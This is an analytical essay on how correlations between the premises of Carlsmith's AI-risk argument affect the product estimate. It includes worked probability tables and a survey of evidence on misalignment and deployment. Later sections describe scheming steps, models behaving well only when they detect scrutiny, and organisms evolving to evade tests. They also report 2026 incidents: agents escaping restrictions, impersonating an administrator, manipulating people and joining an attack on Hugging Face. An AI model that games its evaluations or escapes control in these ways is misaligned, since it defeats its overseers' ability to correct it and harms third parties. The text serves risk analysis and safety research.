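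Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that calculation is usually wrong even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. For any given input, two programs written independently fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Over randomly chosen inputs X, the probability that both fail is

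E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))

The first term on the right is what an engineer would get by assuming independence. The second is the error, which is zero only if every input that can arise is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

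Small errors like this one can become very large when failures are rare. In one of their examples, a single version fails about twice in 10,000 inputs, and a group of versions decides by majority vote. Five versions would bring the failure probability below one in a billion if they failed independently, but allowing for varying difficulty raises the number to seventeen. They also warn against treating a low failure rate as a sign of independence, because the dependence comes from the variance of the difficulty, not its average. Similarly, a premise that a forecaster gives a low probability may still be strongly correlated with others.

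Experiments confirmed that such failures are dependent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. Simultaneous failures were far more common than if the versions had failed independently. Groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were still, on average, ten times as reliable as single versions.

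A worked example in Littlewood and colleagues can also test what a threshold does. In it, no program fails on 99% of inputs. The other 1% are of four kinds, and a random program fails on them with a probability between 10% and 70%, depending on the kind. Over all inputs, a program fails 0.58% of the time, and two programs fail together 0.37% of the time. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only 0.0034% of the time, about 110 times less often.

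Now suppose an engineer learns that the next input is one of the troublesome 1%, but not which kind. This is like learning that AI has passed the capability threshold. Each program now has a 58% chance of failing, and both fail with probability 37%. Multiplying 58% by itself gives 33.6%, only about a tenth too low. The correlation coefficient falls from 0.64 to 0.14. The threshold removes most of the correlation here because the biggest difference in difficulty is between the harmless inputs and the rest. The optimistic view would be nearly right about AI if the difference between weak systems and APS systems were similarly large compared with the differences among APS systems.

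In the software model, both programs have the same difficulty curve, which is why the error is a variance and can't be negative. The misalignment and disempowerment premises have different response curves, so a later version of the model fits them better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered versions written by deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. If the methods have difficulty curves θA and θB, the probability that both versions fail is

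E[θA(X) × θB(X)] = E[θA(X)] × E[θB(X)] + Cov(θA(X), θB(X))

This has the same form as the result for M and D, with capability in place of the input. The covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two versions would then fail together less often than if they failed independently.

Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from two sets of experimental data. Littlewood and colleagues report that the correlation was positive in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative in data from a rather contrived experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs. They conclude that an engineer currently has no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. A forecaster who expects greater capability to make AI easier to align but harder to stop should likewise have evidence for both effects, because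 relying on the negative covariance lowers the estimate of risk.

### Causes other than capability

So far, M and D have been independent at any fixed capability. That is a strong assumption, because capability is unlikely to be their only common cause. An older version of the encyclopedia's entry, *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, gives the example of two commuters, Harry and Johnny, who don't know each other. Both normally take the same 8 a.m. train, but if it is full or has no dining car, each sometimes waits for the next one. Knowing that the train is full doesn't screen off Harry's choice from Johnny's, because the dining car still influences both. The choices are independent only given both facts about the train.

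For AI, the competence of governments and companies might play the part of the dining car. Competent institutions could make misalignment less likely and also make it harder for AI systems to take over, whatever the systems' capability. If r(c) is the covariance between M and D that remains at capability *c*, the complete formula is

Cov(M, D | C ≥ t) = Cov(m(C), p(C) | C ≥ t) + E[r(C) | C ≥ t]

The first term is the part due to capability, and the second is the part due to everything else. The second term could be large even if both response curves were flat above the threshold.

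How a forecaster divides the total between the two terms depends partly on definitions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) faced the same problem in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which studied whether language models make the same mistakes. They analyzed 72 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The models' mistakes looked strongly correlated when they allowed only for each model's general ability. Most of that correlation disappeared once they also allowed for each question's difficulty, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

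But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they used only OpenAI's models, their statistical method classed any question that all of these models got wrong as hard, and they found no remaining correlation. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies, because some questions turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's. They also proved that for any set of yes-or-no outcomes, some hidden variable makes the outcomes independent. With two premises, for example, the variable can record which of the four combinations of true and false is the actual one.

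It is therefore trivially true that something screens off the misalignment premise from the disempowerment premise, but the claim that capability does so is substantial. A forecaster may be tempted to make that claim true by defining capability very broadly, for example by counting a system as more capable whenever the institutions opposing it are weaker. This moves some of the covariance from the second term of the formula to the first without changing the total.

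## What the remaining correlation does to the product estimate

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities is still correct when the premises are correlated above the capability threshold, because the chain rule is exact. But the correlation changes what those probabilities should be, and a forecaster who multiplies correctly can still use the wrong ones.

### Correct multiplication of the wrong numbers

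*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme case in which ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, and any one of them is enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. The chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, if the failures are independent, and 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

The chain rule gives the right answer in both cases. With perfect correlation, the first factor is 0.1 and the other nine are 1, because once one safeguard has failed, the rest are certain to fail. Someone who multiplies ten factors of 0.1 does the arithmetic correctly but has nine of the factors wrong, because they used each safeguard's overall chance of failing instead of its chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed.

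An election forecast shows how hard it can be to tell these mistakes apart. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to less than 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, compare the forecast to winning six coin tosses in a row and blame an assumption of independence. They add that every candidate faced similar hurdles. If all 17 original candidates had a one in 64 chance, their chances would add up to only about 27%, although somebody had to win.

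But six stages at 50% also multiply to one in 64 when 50% is the correct *conditional* probability at every stage, so we can't tell from the product whether Silver assumed independence. The explainer *multiple stage fallacy* instead criticizes the probabilities he gave the later stages. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Two more at 50% each would have left him with a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 75%. A forecaster who seriously imagined in August that Trump would survive four stages should have concluded that he was a much stronger candidate than he looked, and raised the last two probabilities.

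In Carlsmith's argument, the probability that belongs at premise 5 is

P(disempowerment | APS systems, strong incentives, misalignment, damage)

A forecaster might instead imagine the APS systems they already expected and estimate the chance that those systems would succeed if they made a bid for power. That estimate accounts for the capability threshold, but not for what misalignment and a trillion dollars of damage imply about how capable the systems are.

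Making the full update is difficult even for people who know they should. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, defends breaking a prediction into stages. He had used this method to estimate the odds that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had called his estimate an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed that the earlier stages had succeeded. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating a frozen person's brain would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would very probably have cheap, powerful computers.

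The AI premises need this kind of update, in which Kaufman treats an earlier success as evidence about the general level of technology. He concedes that it is "really hard" to imagine several surprising events and absorb what they would imply, and he treats this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also notes that people often use the method to estimate what share of potential customers will buy something, and that it works fairly well there. But a company can measure the conditional probability by counting how many of the customers who reached the checkout went on to pay, while nobody has a comparable record of past worlds with misaligned APS systems.

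### How the earlier premises change beliefs about capability

Misalignment can be evidence that an AI system is capable even though it doesn't make the system more capable, much as a late bus can be evidence of heavy rain.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) calls an observation "good news" about an unknown quantity if the observation is more likely the higher the quantity is. For instance, a period without a failure is good news about a machine's unknown reliability. Milgrom proved that anyone who is uncertain about the quantity should shift their beliefs upward after good news, whatever they believed before. Their probability that the quantity exceeds any given level never falls, and for at least one level it rises. An observation that is equally likely at every level leaves their beliefs unchanged.

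So if the misalignment curve rises with capability, learning that APS systems are misaligned should make a forecaster expect more capable systems. If the curve falls, the forecaster should expect less capable ones. Learning about the damage then shifts these revised beliefs again, in the direction set by the deployment curve. Each update follows Bayes' rule:

P(capability level | evidence) = P(capability level) × P(evidence | capability level) / P(evidence)

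### Three bands of capability

Suppose a forecaster accepts premises 1 and 2 and divides the range above the threshold into three bands. Systems in the low band barely qualify as APS, and those in the high band are vastly superhuman. The numbers below are invented, but chosen so that the averages match Carlsmith's credences for premises 3 to 5.

| | Low band | Middle band | High band | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
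| Probability of the band | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Misalignment premise | 20% | 50% | 75% | 40% |
| Deployment premise | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 65% |
| Disempowerment premise | 10% | 60% | 85% | 40% |

Each probability within a band already assumes that the earlier premises are true. For example, the 60% for disempowerment in the middle band applies to a future in which systems in that band are misaligned and have done a trillion dollars of damage. The forecaster has therefore conditioned correctly within each band, but has not updated the weights on the bands. The averages in the last column still use 50%, 30% and 20%, even though misalignment and damage are evidence about which band the systems are in.

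Multiplying the three averages gives 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40, or 10.4%. To find the true joint probability, the forecaster has to multiply within each band first and average afterward:

- Low band: 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 1%
- Middle band: 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5%
- High band: 0.75 × 0.875 × 0.85 = 55.8%

The products for each band, weighted by the bands' probabilities, average 18.4%, almost twice the product of the averages. The difference is the covariance effect from the previous section with a third curve added.

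The chain rule gives the same 18.4% if the forecaster updates the band probabilities after each premise. The low band has an initial probability of 50%, and systems in it are misaligned 20% of the time, so the probability that a system is both in the low band and misaligned is 10%. The probability of misalignment across all bands is 40%. Given misalignment, the low band's probability is therefore 10/40, or 25%. The other figures follow in the same way.

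| What the forecaster has assumed so far | Low band | Middle band | High band | Probability of the next premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems and strong incentives | 50% | 30% | 20% | Misalignment: 40% |
| Misalignment as well | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | Deployment: 73% |
| Damage as well | 17% | 38% | 45% | Disempowerment: 63% |

The high band starts as the least likely of the three and ends as the most likely, so by premise 5 the forecaster should mostly be thinking about systems that seemed improbable at premise 3. The low band starts with half of the probability but accounts for only 3% of the futures in which all three premises are true.

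The correct conditional probabilities are therefore 73% for deployment and 63% for disempowerment, rather than the averages of 65% and 40%. Carlsmith's credences for premises 1, 2 and 6 multiply to 49.4%, so the product of all six premises rises from 5.1% to 9.1%. If the probability of premise 1 is now nearly 100%, as the AI systems of late 2026 suggest, the same correction raises the product from 7.9% to 14.0%.

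Most of the error comes from premise 5. A forecaster who corrects only the deployment figure gets a joint probability of 11.8%, while one who corrects only the disempowerment figure gets 16.3%. Disempowerment varies far more between the bands than deployment does, from 10% to 85%, so reweighting the bands affects it more. Misalignment alone would raise the probability of disempowerment from 40% to 57%. The damage adds only the last six points because the deployment curve is flatter than the misalignment curve.

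Kaufman worries that forecasters may not fully absorb hypothetical events. If a forecaster knows about the problem but moves only halfway from each average to the correct figure, the estimates are 69% for deployment and 51% for disempowerment. The joint probability is then 14.2% and the total 7.0%, so about half of the error remains.

### If more capable systems are easier to align

Now suppose that misalignment becomes *less* likely as capability rises, perhaps because more capable systems better understand what people want from them. Its probability is 55% in the low band, 30% in the middle band and 17.5% in the high band. The average is still 40%, and the other two curves are unchanged.

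Now, learning that the systems are misaligned raises the probability of the low band from 50% to 69% and lowers that of the high band from 20% to 9%. The correct figure for deployment falls to 59%. Damage is still more likely with stronger systems, so assuming damage partly reverses the first update and lowers the low band's probability to 58%. The correct figure for disempowerment is then 34%. The joint probability is 8.0%, below the 10.4% that the averages gave, and the total is 4.0%.

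| How misalignment changes with capability | Premises 3 to 5 together | All six premises |
|---|---|---|
| Rises (20%, 50%, 75%) | 18.4% | 9.1% |
| Stays at 40% | 12.4% | 6.1% |
| Falls (55%, 30%, 17.5%) | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| *Multiplying the averages, in all three cases* | *10.4%* | *5.1%* |

Reversing the misalignment curve lowers the total by about one percentage point, whereas the rising curve raised it by four. The decrease is smaller because the deployment and disempowerment curves still rise together, which partly offsets the falling misalignment curve.

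The row with a constant 40% complicates the optimistic view, because one flat curve is enough to remove the covariance with two premises but not with three. In this row misalignment doesn't depend on capability, yet the total is still a percentage point too low, because damage is still evidence of capability and capability still affects disempowerment. Unless opposite effects happen to cancel, at least two of the three curves have to be flat before the forecaster can safely ignore differences in capability.

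An argument for pessimism can contain the same mistake. *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* is a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI. The pessimist imagines that two dozen things change once AI is too powerful for people to correct, and doubts that alignment would survive every change on the first try. The optimist replies that twenty-four independent conditions at 95% each have a joint probability of only 29%, and would need about 99.6% each to reach 90%. But the conditions may not be independent. A training method that has coped with the first ten changes is probably robust, so its chance of coping with the eleventh should be higher. A forecaster who treats the steps as independent is therefore liable to underestimate the risk if they lead to catastrophe and overestimate it if they lead to safety.

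### What this means for Carlsmith's estimate

The 9.1% is not a better estimate of existential risk than Carlsmith's 5.1%, because the curves behind it are invented. Other curves with the same averages give different totals, as happened with the reversal.

Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is also conditional on misalignment and a trillion dollars of damage. If he fully accounted for what those conditions imply about capability, replacing the 40% with 63% would count the effect twice. The example shows how far off a forecaster's estimate would be if they skipped this update. Finding out whether real forecasters skip it would require evidence about how they assign their probabilities.

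Suppose instead that 40% is the correct figure *after* the update, and that the disempowerment curve has the same shape as before but is lower throughout. The forecaster should then give about 26%, the average over the original bands, when picturing APS systems in general, and 40% when picturing systems that are misaligned and have done great damage. A forecaster who gives 40% in both cases might think that capability has little effect on disempowerment, or might have forgotten to update.

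A third possibility is that damage gives people a reason to act, as well as evidence about capability. Carlsmith expects that serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps large-scale bans on some automated systems. He mentions that the use of nuclear power fell after nuclear accidents. Suppose the disempowerment figures in the table left out this response, and that it would cut the probability by a third in every band. The 63% would fall to 42%, very close to the forecaster's initial 40%, but only because two large effects nearly canceled out.

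### Competence and speed at a fixed capability

The premises have common causes other than capability. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that if the first few premises come true, some underlying force probably makes the later ones likely too. Carlsmith agrees and suggests three candidates: fast or concentrated progress in AI, general incompetence in civilization's response, and Yudkowsky's pessimistic views being right in general.

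Incompetence could affect several stages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats preventing a catastrophe and recovering from it as separate steps, but warns that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both.

Suppose that in the middle band, governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. The deployment premise has a probability of 60% if they are competent and 90% if they are incompetent, and the disempowerment premise has probabilities of 35% and 85%. The averages are 75% and 60%, as in the table. But a trillion dollars of damage is evidence of incompetence, and raises its probability from 50% to 60%. The correct probability of disempowerment, given that the deployment premise is true, is then 65%. A forecaster who averaged over the two kinds of government and wrote 60% would make the same mistake within the band that the bands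 were meant to prevent.

Competence may not always lower the risk, though. Carlsmith told Soares that some apparent incompetence could help, such as instinctive suspicion of new technology, a fierce backlash to small accidents, or very heavy regulation. If so, the governments that look least competent might stop some dangerous deployments that more measured ones would allow.

The speed of progress can link the premises in a similar way. Two futures may both end with systems in the middle band, one after twenty years and the other after two years. Carlsmith points out that rapid progress leaves less time to learn from alignment failures and correct them, and causes more upheaval in general. It also gives an AI system or developer a few months ahead of its rivals a larger advantage in capability. A forecaster who learns that APS systems have done a trillion dollars of damage should therefore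 consider both that the systems may be strong and that progress may have been fast.

The third candidate, that Yudkowsky is right, may correlate a forecaster's beliefs about the premises even where the underlying facts are largely unrelated. Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when APS systems arrive or how well society responds. But if alignment proved as hard as Yudkowsky expects, a forecaster would have reason to trust his judgment on other questions, including whether humans could stop a misaligned system. This correlation belongs in the calculation as much as the others do, because the six probabilities are degrees of belief.

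Ignoring a hidden common cause can lead lenders to badly underestimate their losses. The standard way to estimate losses on corporate debt was to assume that companies' defaults are correlated only through risk factors that analysts can observe. Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009), in *Frailty Correlated Default*, tested this assumption on US companies between 1979 and 2004 and found strong evidence of hidden common factors as well. On their test portfolios, the standard method underestimated extreme losses by about a factor of ten.

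An error that large is impossible with three premises whose average probabilities are 40%, 65% and 40%. However strongly capability, competence, speed and other factors correlate the premises, the probability that all three are true can't exceed that of the least likely one, 40%. That is a little under four times the product of the averages. With Carlsmith's other credences unchanged, the total could be at most 19.8%.

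## Misalignment and deployment as capability rises

Nobody has measured a response curve for any of Carlsmith's premises. But there are arguments about which way the curves for the misalignment and deployment premises should slope, a few estimates for particular levels of capability, and some evidence from the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. The most capable of those systems are at or near the capability threshold, so the evidence from them mostly concerns the bottom of the range above it.

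### What alignment in practice requires

Carlsmith distinguishes a fully aligned system, which would never seek power in unintended ways on any input, from one that is aligned in practice, which avoids this on the inputs it will actually get. He expects full alignment to be very difficult, but the misalignment premise is about alignment in practice, which he finds much harder to judge. That is one reason he gives the premise only 40%.

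To show how capability affects alignment in practice, Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. This needn't be a problem as long as Bob earns his pay, has no access to the company bank account and expects to get caught if he steals. If Bob becomes a much better hacker, the same precautions may fail, even though his goals haven't changed. Similarly, Carlsmith notes that few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check.

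If goals and precautions stay the same, greater capability creates more situations in which seeking power is worthwhile. The misalignment curve therefore rises with capability unless developers improve the goals or precautions fast enough to offset this effect.

### Why alignment might get harder

Capability could also affect the goals themselves, or how well developers can detect bad ones.

*Evaluators may become worse at judging a system's work.* Much of training rewards outputs that evaluators rate highly. A high rating is a good sign of good work as long as the evaluator can follow what the system did. As systems improve, their work becomes longer and less familiar, and evaluators miss more of its faults. Training then rewards some of the faulty work, and the system learns to satisfy the evaluator. Carlsmith mentions a robot hand trained on human ratings that learned to look as if it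 was grasping an object when it wasn't.

Suppose one output in ten has a hidden fault. If an evaluator catches 90% of the faults, about 1% of the outputs they approve are faulty. If they catch only 20%, the share is about 8%.

This mechanism depends on the gap between a system and its evaluators. Developers can use AI to help check AI, and if the checkers improve as quickly as the systems they check, the curve could stay flat. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI and invented its method of training models on human feedback. Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for exploitable rewards will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. That suggests the curve stays fairly low for a while and then rises,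 though several approaches together might do better than any one. Christiano also hopes AI systems will find a solution themselves.

*A system may understand when good behavior in training serves its other goals.* Carlsmith calls this scheming when the system's purpose is to gain power later. It takes several steps:

1. The system has a goal that extends beyond its training.
2. It understands that it is in training, and what its developers reward.
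3. It works out that doing well will lead to deployment, and so to more influence over the world.
4. It behaves well for that reason, and its developers can't tell it apart from an aligned system.

More capable systems should be better at the second and third steps, and more convincing at the fourth. Carlsmith compares children's lies, which adults easily spot, with lies told by adults much cleverer than the listener.

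But strategic awareness is already part of the definition of an APS system, so much of the understanding that scheming requires may be in place at the threshold. Skill still varies above it. A crude version of scheming doesn't need understanding. Carlsmith retells how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop replicating during it. When he randomized the test's inputs, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some got through. If selection alone can produce this behavior, the curve may start higher at the threshold and rise less steeply above it.

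*Longer tasks may reward planning further ahead.* People want AI to run factories, manage experiments and carry out other projects that take months or years. Training on tasks with many steps rewards actions that only pay off later, so it will tend to produce systems with longer-term plans. Such systems have more time to gain power and use it, and more reason to make temporary sacrifices, such as behaving well until deployment. Carlsmith thinks developers could reduce the danger by building systems with short-term goals, but he expects competition to push developers toward long-term ones.

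Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, take this argument furthest. They consider AI that can automate large scientific projects. Such projects require achieving an outcome despite new and varied obstacles, so they argue that any AI capable of them will be well described as acting to achieve goals. They also argue that if developers build such AI with current methods, it will pursue unintended and catastrophic goals. A system that barely qualifies as APS might do one branch of science well without being able to manage a large project, so their argument is stronger for systems further above the threshold.

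### Why alignment might get easier, or no harder

Many well-known failures of AI training look like misunderstandings. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers rewarded a system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. A system that understood its developers would have known that they wanted it to finish the race. If ignorance of what people want causes much of misalignment, more capable systems should be less misaligned.

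Carlsmith answers that understanding a goal is different from pursuing it. An agent that wants bananas might understand aligned behavior better than people do, and behave accordingly as long as they reward it with bananas. But he allows for a better version of the argument. Once systems are sophisticated enough to understand what their training rewards, the best performers might be those that value it for its own sake. Evolution couldn't easily have made early humans want to pass on their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model has learned from text what "helpful" and "honest" mean before its developers train it to be either, so the training can build on those concepts.

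This is a reason for optimism, but most of the gain probably comes below the threshold. The leading models of late 2026 already understand ordinary instructions well. More capability can't remove many misunderstandings if few remain, so the argument supports a curve that falls before the threshold and is nearly flat after it.

The philosopher David Wallace, who reviewed a draft of Carlsmith's report, suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build APS systems. He also doubted that developers would teach AI its goals through anything as crude as training data. If he is right, anyone who can build an APS system already knows much of what they need to align it. This would lower the whole misalignment curve, but it doesn't by itself determine whether the curve rises or falls above the threshold. Wallace's argument also looks weaker than it did in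 2021, because developers have since brought AI to the threshold, or close to it, largely by training on data and rewards, and they still understand the resulting goals poorly.

An anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, suggested that increasing a system's capability might require better control over how it makes decisions. If so, developers couldn't reach higher capability levels without solving more of the alignment problem, and the curve would stay flat or fall. Carlsmith accepts part of this. A household robot that sometimes kills the cat won't sell, so developers need some alignment to make a useful product. But commercial pressure rewards good behavior in situations that developers and customers can observe. It gives less reason to expect good behavior when a system has a rare chance to gain power and nobody is likely to notice.

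All the arguments for a rising curve depend on bad goals leading a system to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defenses of instrumental convergence and concludes that none establishes a strong enough version of the claim to support the argument for existential risk. Carlsmith himself describes how this step could fail: a system that runs an electrical grid might plan carefully to send electricity only to town A when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well, but never consider plans for taking over more computers. But he thinks it would be a "delicate dance" to train a system that understands the uses of power, has bad goals and consistently ignores the connection. He also calls this part of the argument one of the most likely places for his abstractions to mislead.

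A forecaster who agrees with Thorstad should draw a misalignment curve that is low at every capability level. Such a curve can't vary much, so its covariance with the other premises is small. That covariance could still be large relative to a very small total, because a rise from 0.1% to 5% is fiftyfold.

### Estimates for particular levels of capability

Most published estimates concern scheming, which is only one form of misalignment. In 2023, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that was somewhat better than human level, understood its own situation and had standard training on long, real-world tasks. He added that the risk is higher for more powerful models because they may be better able to escape or take over. In January 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also estimated 25% for the first AIs able to replace top human experts.

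*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* gives a lower figure, 15%, for the first AIs that can speed up alignment research tenfold. Its author might have guessed 25% in 2022. The post looks at models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models learn most of what they know from human text, so their reasoning tends to resemble that of a person trying to solve the problem. Further training with rewards mostly teaches them better ways of solving problems, and the author thinks this puts little pressure on them to scheme.

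The 15% includes the effect of whatever countermeasures developers take, while Carlsmith's 25% is for standard training, so the two don't measure quite the same thing. The author also says these arguments hardly change their view of vastly superhuman AI. This matters more for the response curve, because greater confidence about lower capability levels and unchanged worry about the highest make it steeper.

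Another forecaster, writing on an AI forum in 2025, estimated the chance that scheming would appear at each of several capability levels, assuming it hadn't appeared at a lower one. The "professional" level is roughly the ability of the 100,000th most capable human, which the forecaster links to the automation of AI research. The last row is calculated from the forecaster's numbers.

| Developer's approach to safety | Weight | Next generation after 2025 | Professional | Best human | Superhuman |
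|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with time set aside for safety | 40% | 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A small group of staff who care about safety | 45% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 12% |
| Almost nobody takes safety seriously | 15% | 18% | 50% | 70% | 12% |
| *Average over the remaining futures* | | *10%* | *22%* | *23%* | *11%* |

The average falls at the superhuman level because developers in these futures already have very capable AIs that don't scheme and can help align the next ones. But the misalignment curve should show the chance that systems at a given level are misaligned, whether or not the problem first appeared there. If scheming persists once it has appeared, the cumulative chances are about 10%, 30%, 46% and 52%, so the curve keeps rising. If developers always eliminate scheming before they build the next level, the curve rises and then falls, as in the last row. The forecaster's view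 lies between these two cases, because they expect scheming systems to make later ones more likely to scheme, for example by sabotaging research.

For careful developers, the risk is the same at the top three capability levels, while for careless ones it climbs to 70% before it drops. This suggests that the effects of capability and competence don't simply add up, and that competence may determine whether capability matters. The numbers are one forecaster's guesses, described as "based on vibes", but the pattern is plausible. Someone who expects developers to be careful therefore has a better reason to draw a flat curve.

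### What the systems of 2025 and 2026 add

Carlsmith's later essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* points out that developers can't safely test directly whether an AI would take a real opportunity to go rogue. They have to infer the answer from how the AI behaves when the opportunity is fake or small, and a capable system may notice the difference.

Better results on such tests are therefore ambiguous. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a July 2026 paper by the organization, which studies deception by AI. The paper examines whether models are becoming aligned or just getting better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards. Visible misbehavior is declining in frontier models, but the paper finds that the reinforcement learning that companies use on their real products increases reward-seeking. This fits the worry about evaluators well, but the paper doesn't compare systems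 at different distances above the threshold, and seeking a high score is different from seeking power.

Training against scheming can create the same ambiguity. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* warns that a model could score perfectly by behaving well only when it expects scrutiny. OpenAI tried to avoid this by teaching its models the principles behind the rules and having them reason about those principles. If models get better at detecting scrutiny faster than the tests improve, the measured rate of bad behavior could fall while the misalignment curve rises.

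There is some evidence that this ability grows with training. In the comments on the post about reasoning models, a researcher who had worked on a joint study with OpenAI said that one experimental model became dramatically more aware of its situation as OpenAI trained it for capability. The model reasoned at length about what the reward might be. The post's author replied that the examples came from test environments designed to tempt models into breaking rules, and expected less deception where rule-breaking was a less obvious option.

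The incidents of 2026 involved real systems outside the laboratory. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes of agents within OpenAI to May and the first attacks on other companies to July. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on their tasks together. Some posed as an administrator by replacing one letter of the username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to manipulate people.

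The largest incident was the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated it in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation would score them. This aim is closer to the reward-seeking in Apollo's study than to a long-term plan for power, but the agents still gained access that nobody had meant them to have.

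These events show that systems near the threshold will sometimes escape their restrictions and break into other people's computers. They don't show how misalignment changes with capability, because nobody gave weaker models the same tasks and opportunities. Suppose 2% of agents would attack another company if they could. If 5% of those agents have the skill to succeed, one agent in 1,000 carries out a successful attack. If 50% have the skill, one in 100 does. The number of incidents rises tenfold even though the agents are no more inclined to attack.

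A study of conversations that people shared on X has a similar weakness. Researchers searched more than 183,000 transcripts and found 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number increased 4.9 times, while posts discussing scheming increased only 1.7 times, so greater public interest doesn't seem to explain the whole rise. But people were also giving agents longer tasks and more access to their computers, which creates more chances for incidents.

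During incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, models discounted evidence that they were on the real internet. A more capable model might have recognized this and stopped, which is one way misalignment could fall as capability rises. But a more capable model might also be better at recognizing when it is in a test, which would make its good behavior there less informative.

Misalignment seems more likely to rise than fall as AI becomes more capable, at least for developers who don't improve their oversight methods very quickly. The best reasons to expect alignment to become easier, such as better understanding of instructions, apply mainly to capability levels that AI has already passed. How steeply misalignment will rise is very uncertain, and a forecaster who trusts AI-assisted oversight could reasonably expect it to stay flat for several generations.

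### Will people deploy more dangerous systems?

The deployment premise is conditional on misaligned systems being much easier to build than aligned ones. Whether anyone then uses the misaligned systems depends mainly on how useful they are, how safe they appear and how cautious people have become.

More capable AI systems are, almost by definition, more useful. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, which will design vaccines or business strategies in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about helping people and would take power if it got them more food. But he thinks it would become very hard to leave them in the laboratory during a pandemic, or when a rival company or country was already using them. Similarly, developers give up more by not deploying an AI system when it is more capable.

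A more capable misaligned system may also look safer, because it can predict the results of its actions more accurately and will make fewer of the mistakes that reveal misalignment. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to provide warnings, because they are more likely to misbehave where people can catch and correct them. But if those warnings become rarer as systems improve, direct evidence of misalignment will be hardest to find in the most capable systems, where people need it most.

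Caution works in the opposite direction. A safety failure can be very expensive for a company. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in canceled orders. People who build a system that could cause a catastrophe also have reason to fear for themselves and their families, and governments have more reason to regulate it.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the result could go either way. In the model, a developer deploys a system if the benefit exceeds the expected loss, which is the loss from misalignment multiplied by the probability the developer assigns to misalignment.

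| | Benefit | Loss if misaligned | Developer's probability of misalignment | Expected loss | Deploys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System that barely qualifies | 1 | 10 | 20% | 2 | No |
| Stronger system that passes more tests | 10 | 50 | 10% | 5 | Yes |
| The same stronger system under strict liability | 10 | 200 | 10% | 20 | No |

In deciding whether to deploy, a developer weighs the loss it expects to bear itself. Much of the harm from a misaligned system would fall on other people, including future generations, and Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Regulation and liability can bring the developer's loss closer to the total loss, but they have to apply to everyone who can build such a system. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of deploying, the probability that at least one does is about 65%. Their decisions aren't independent, though, since a deployment by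 one puts pressure on the others, and a public disaster may frighten all of them.

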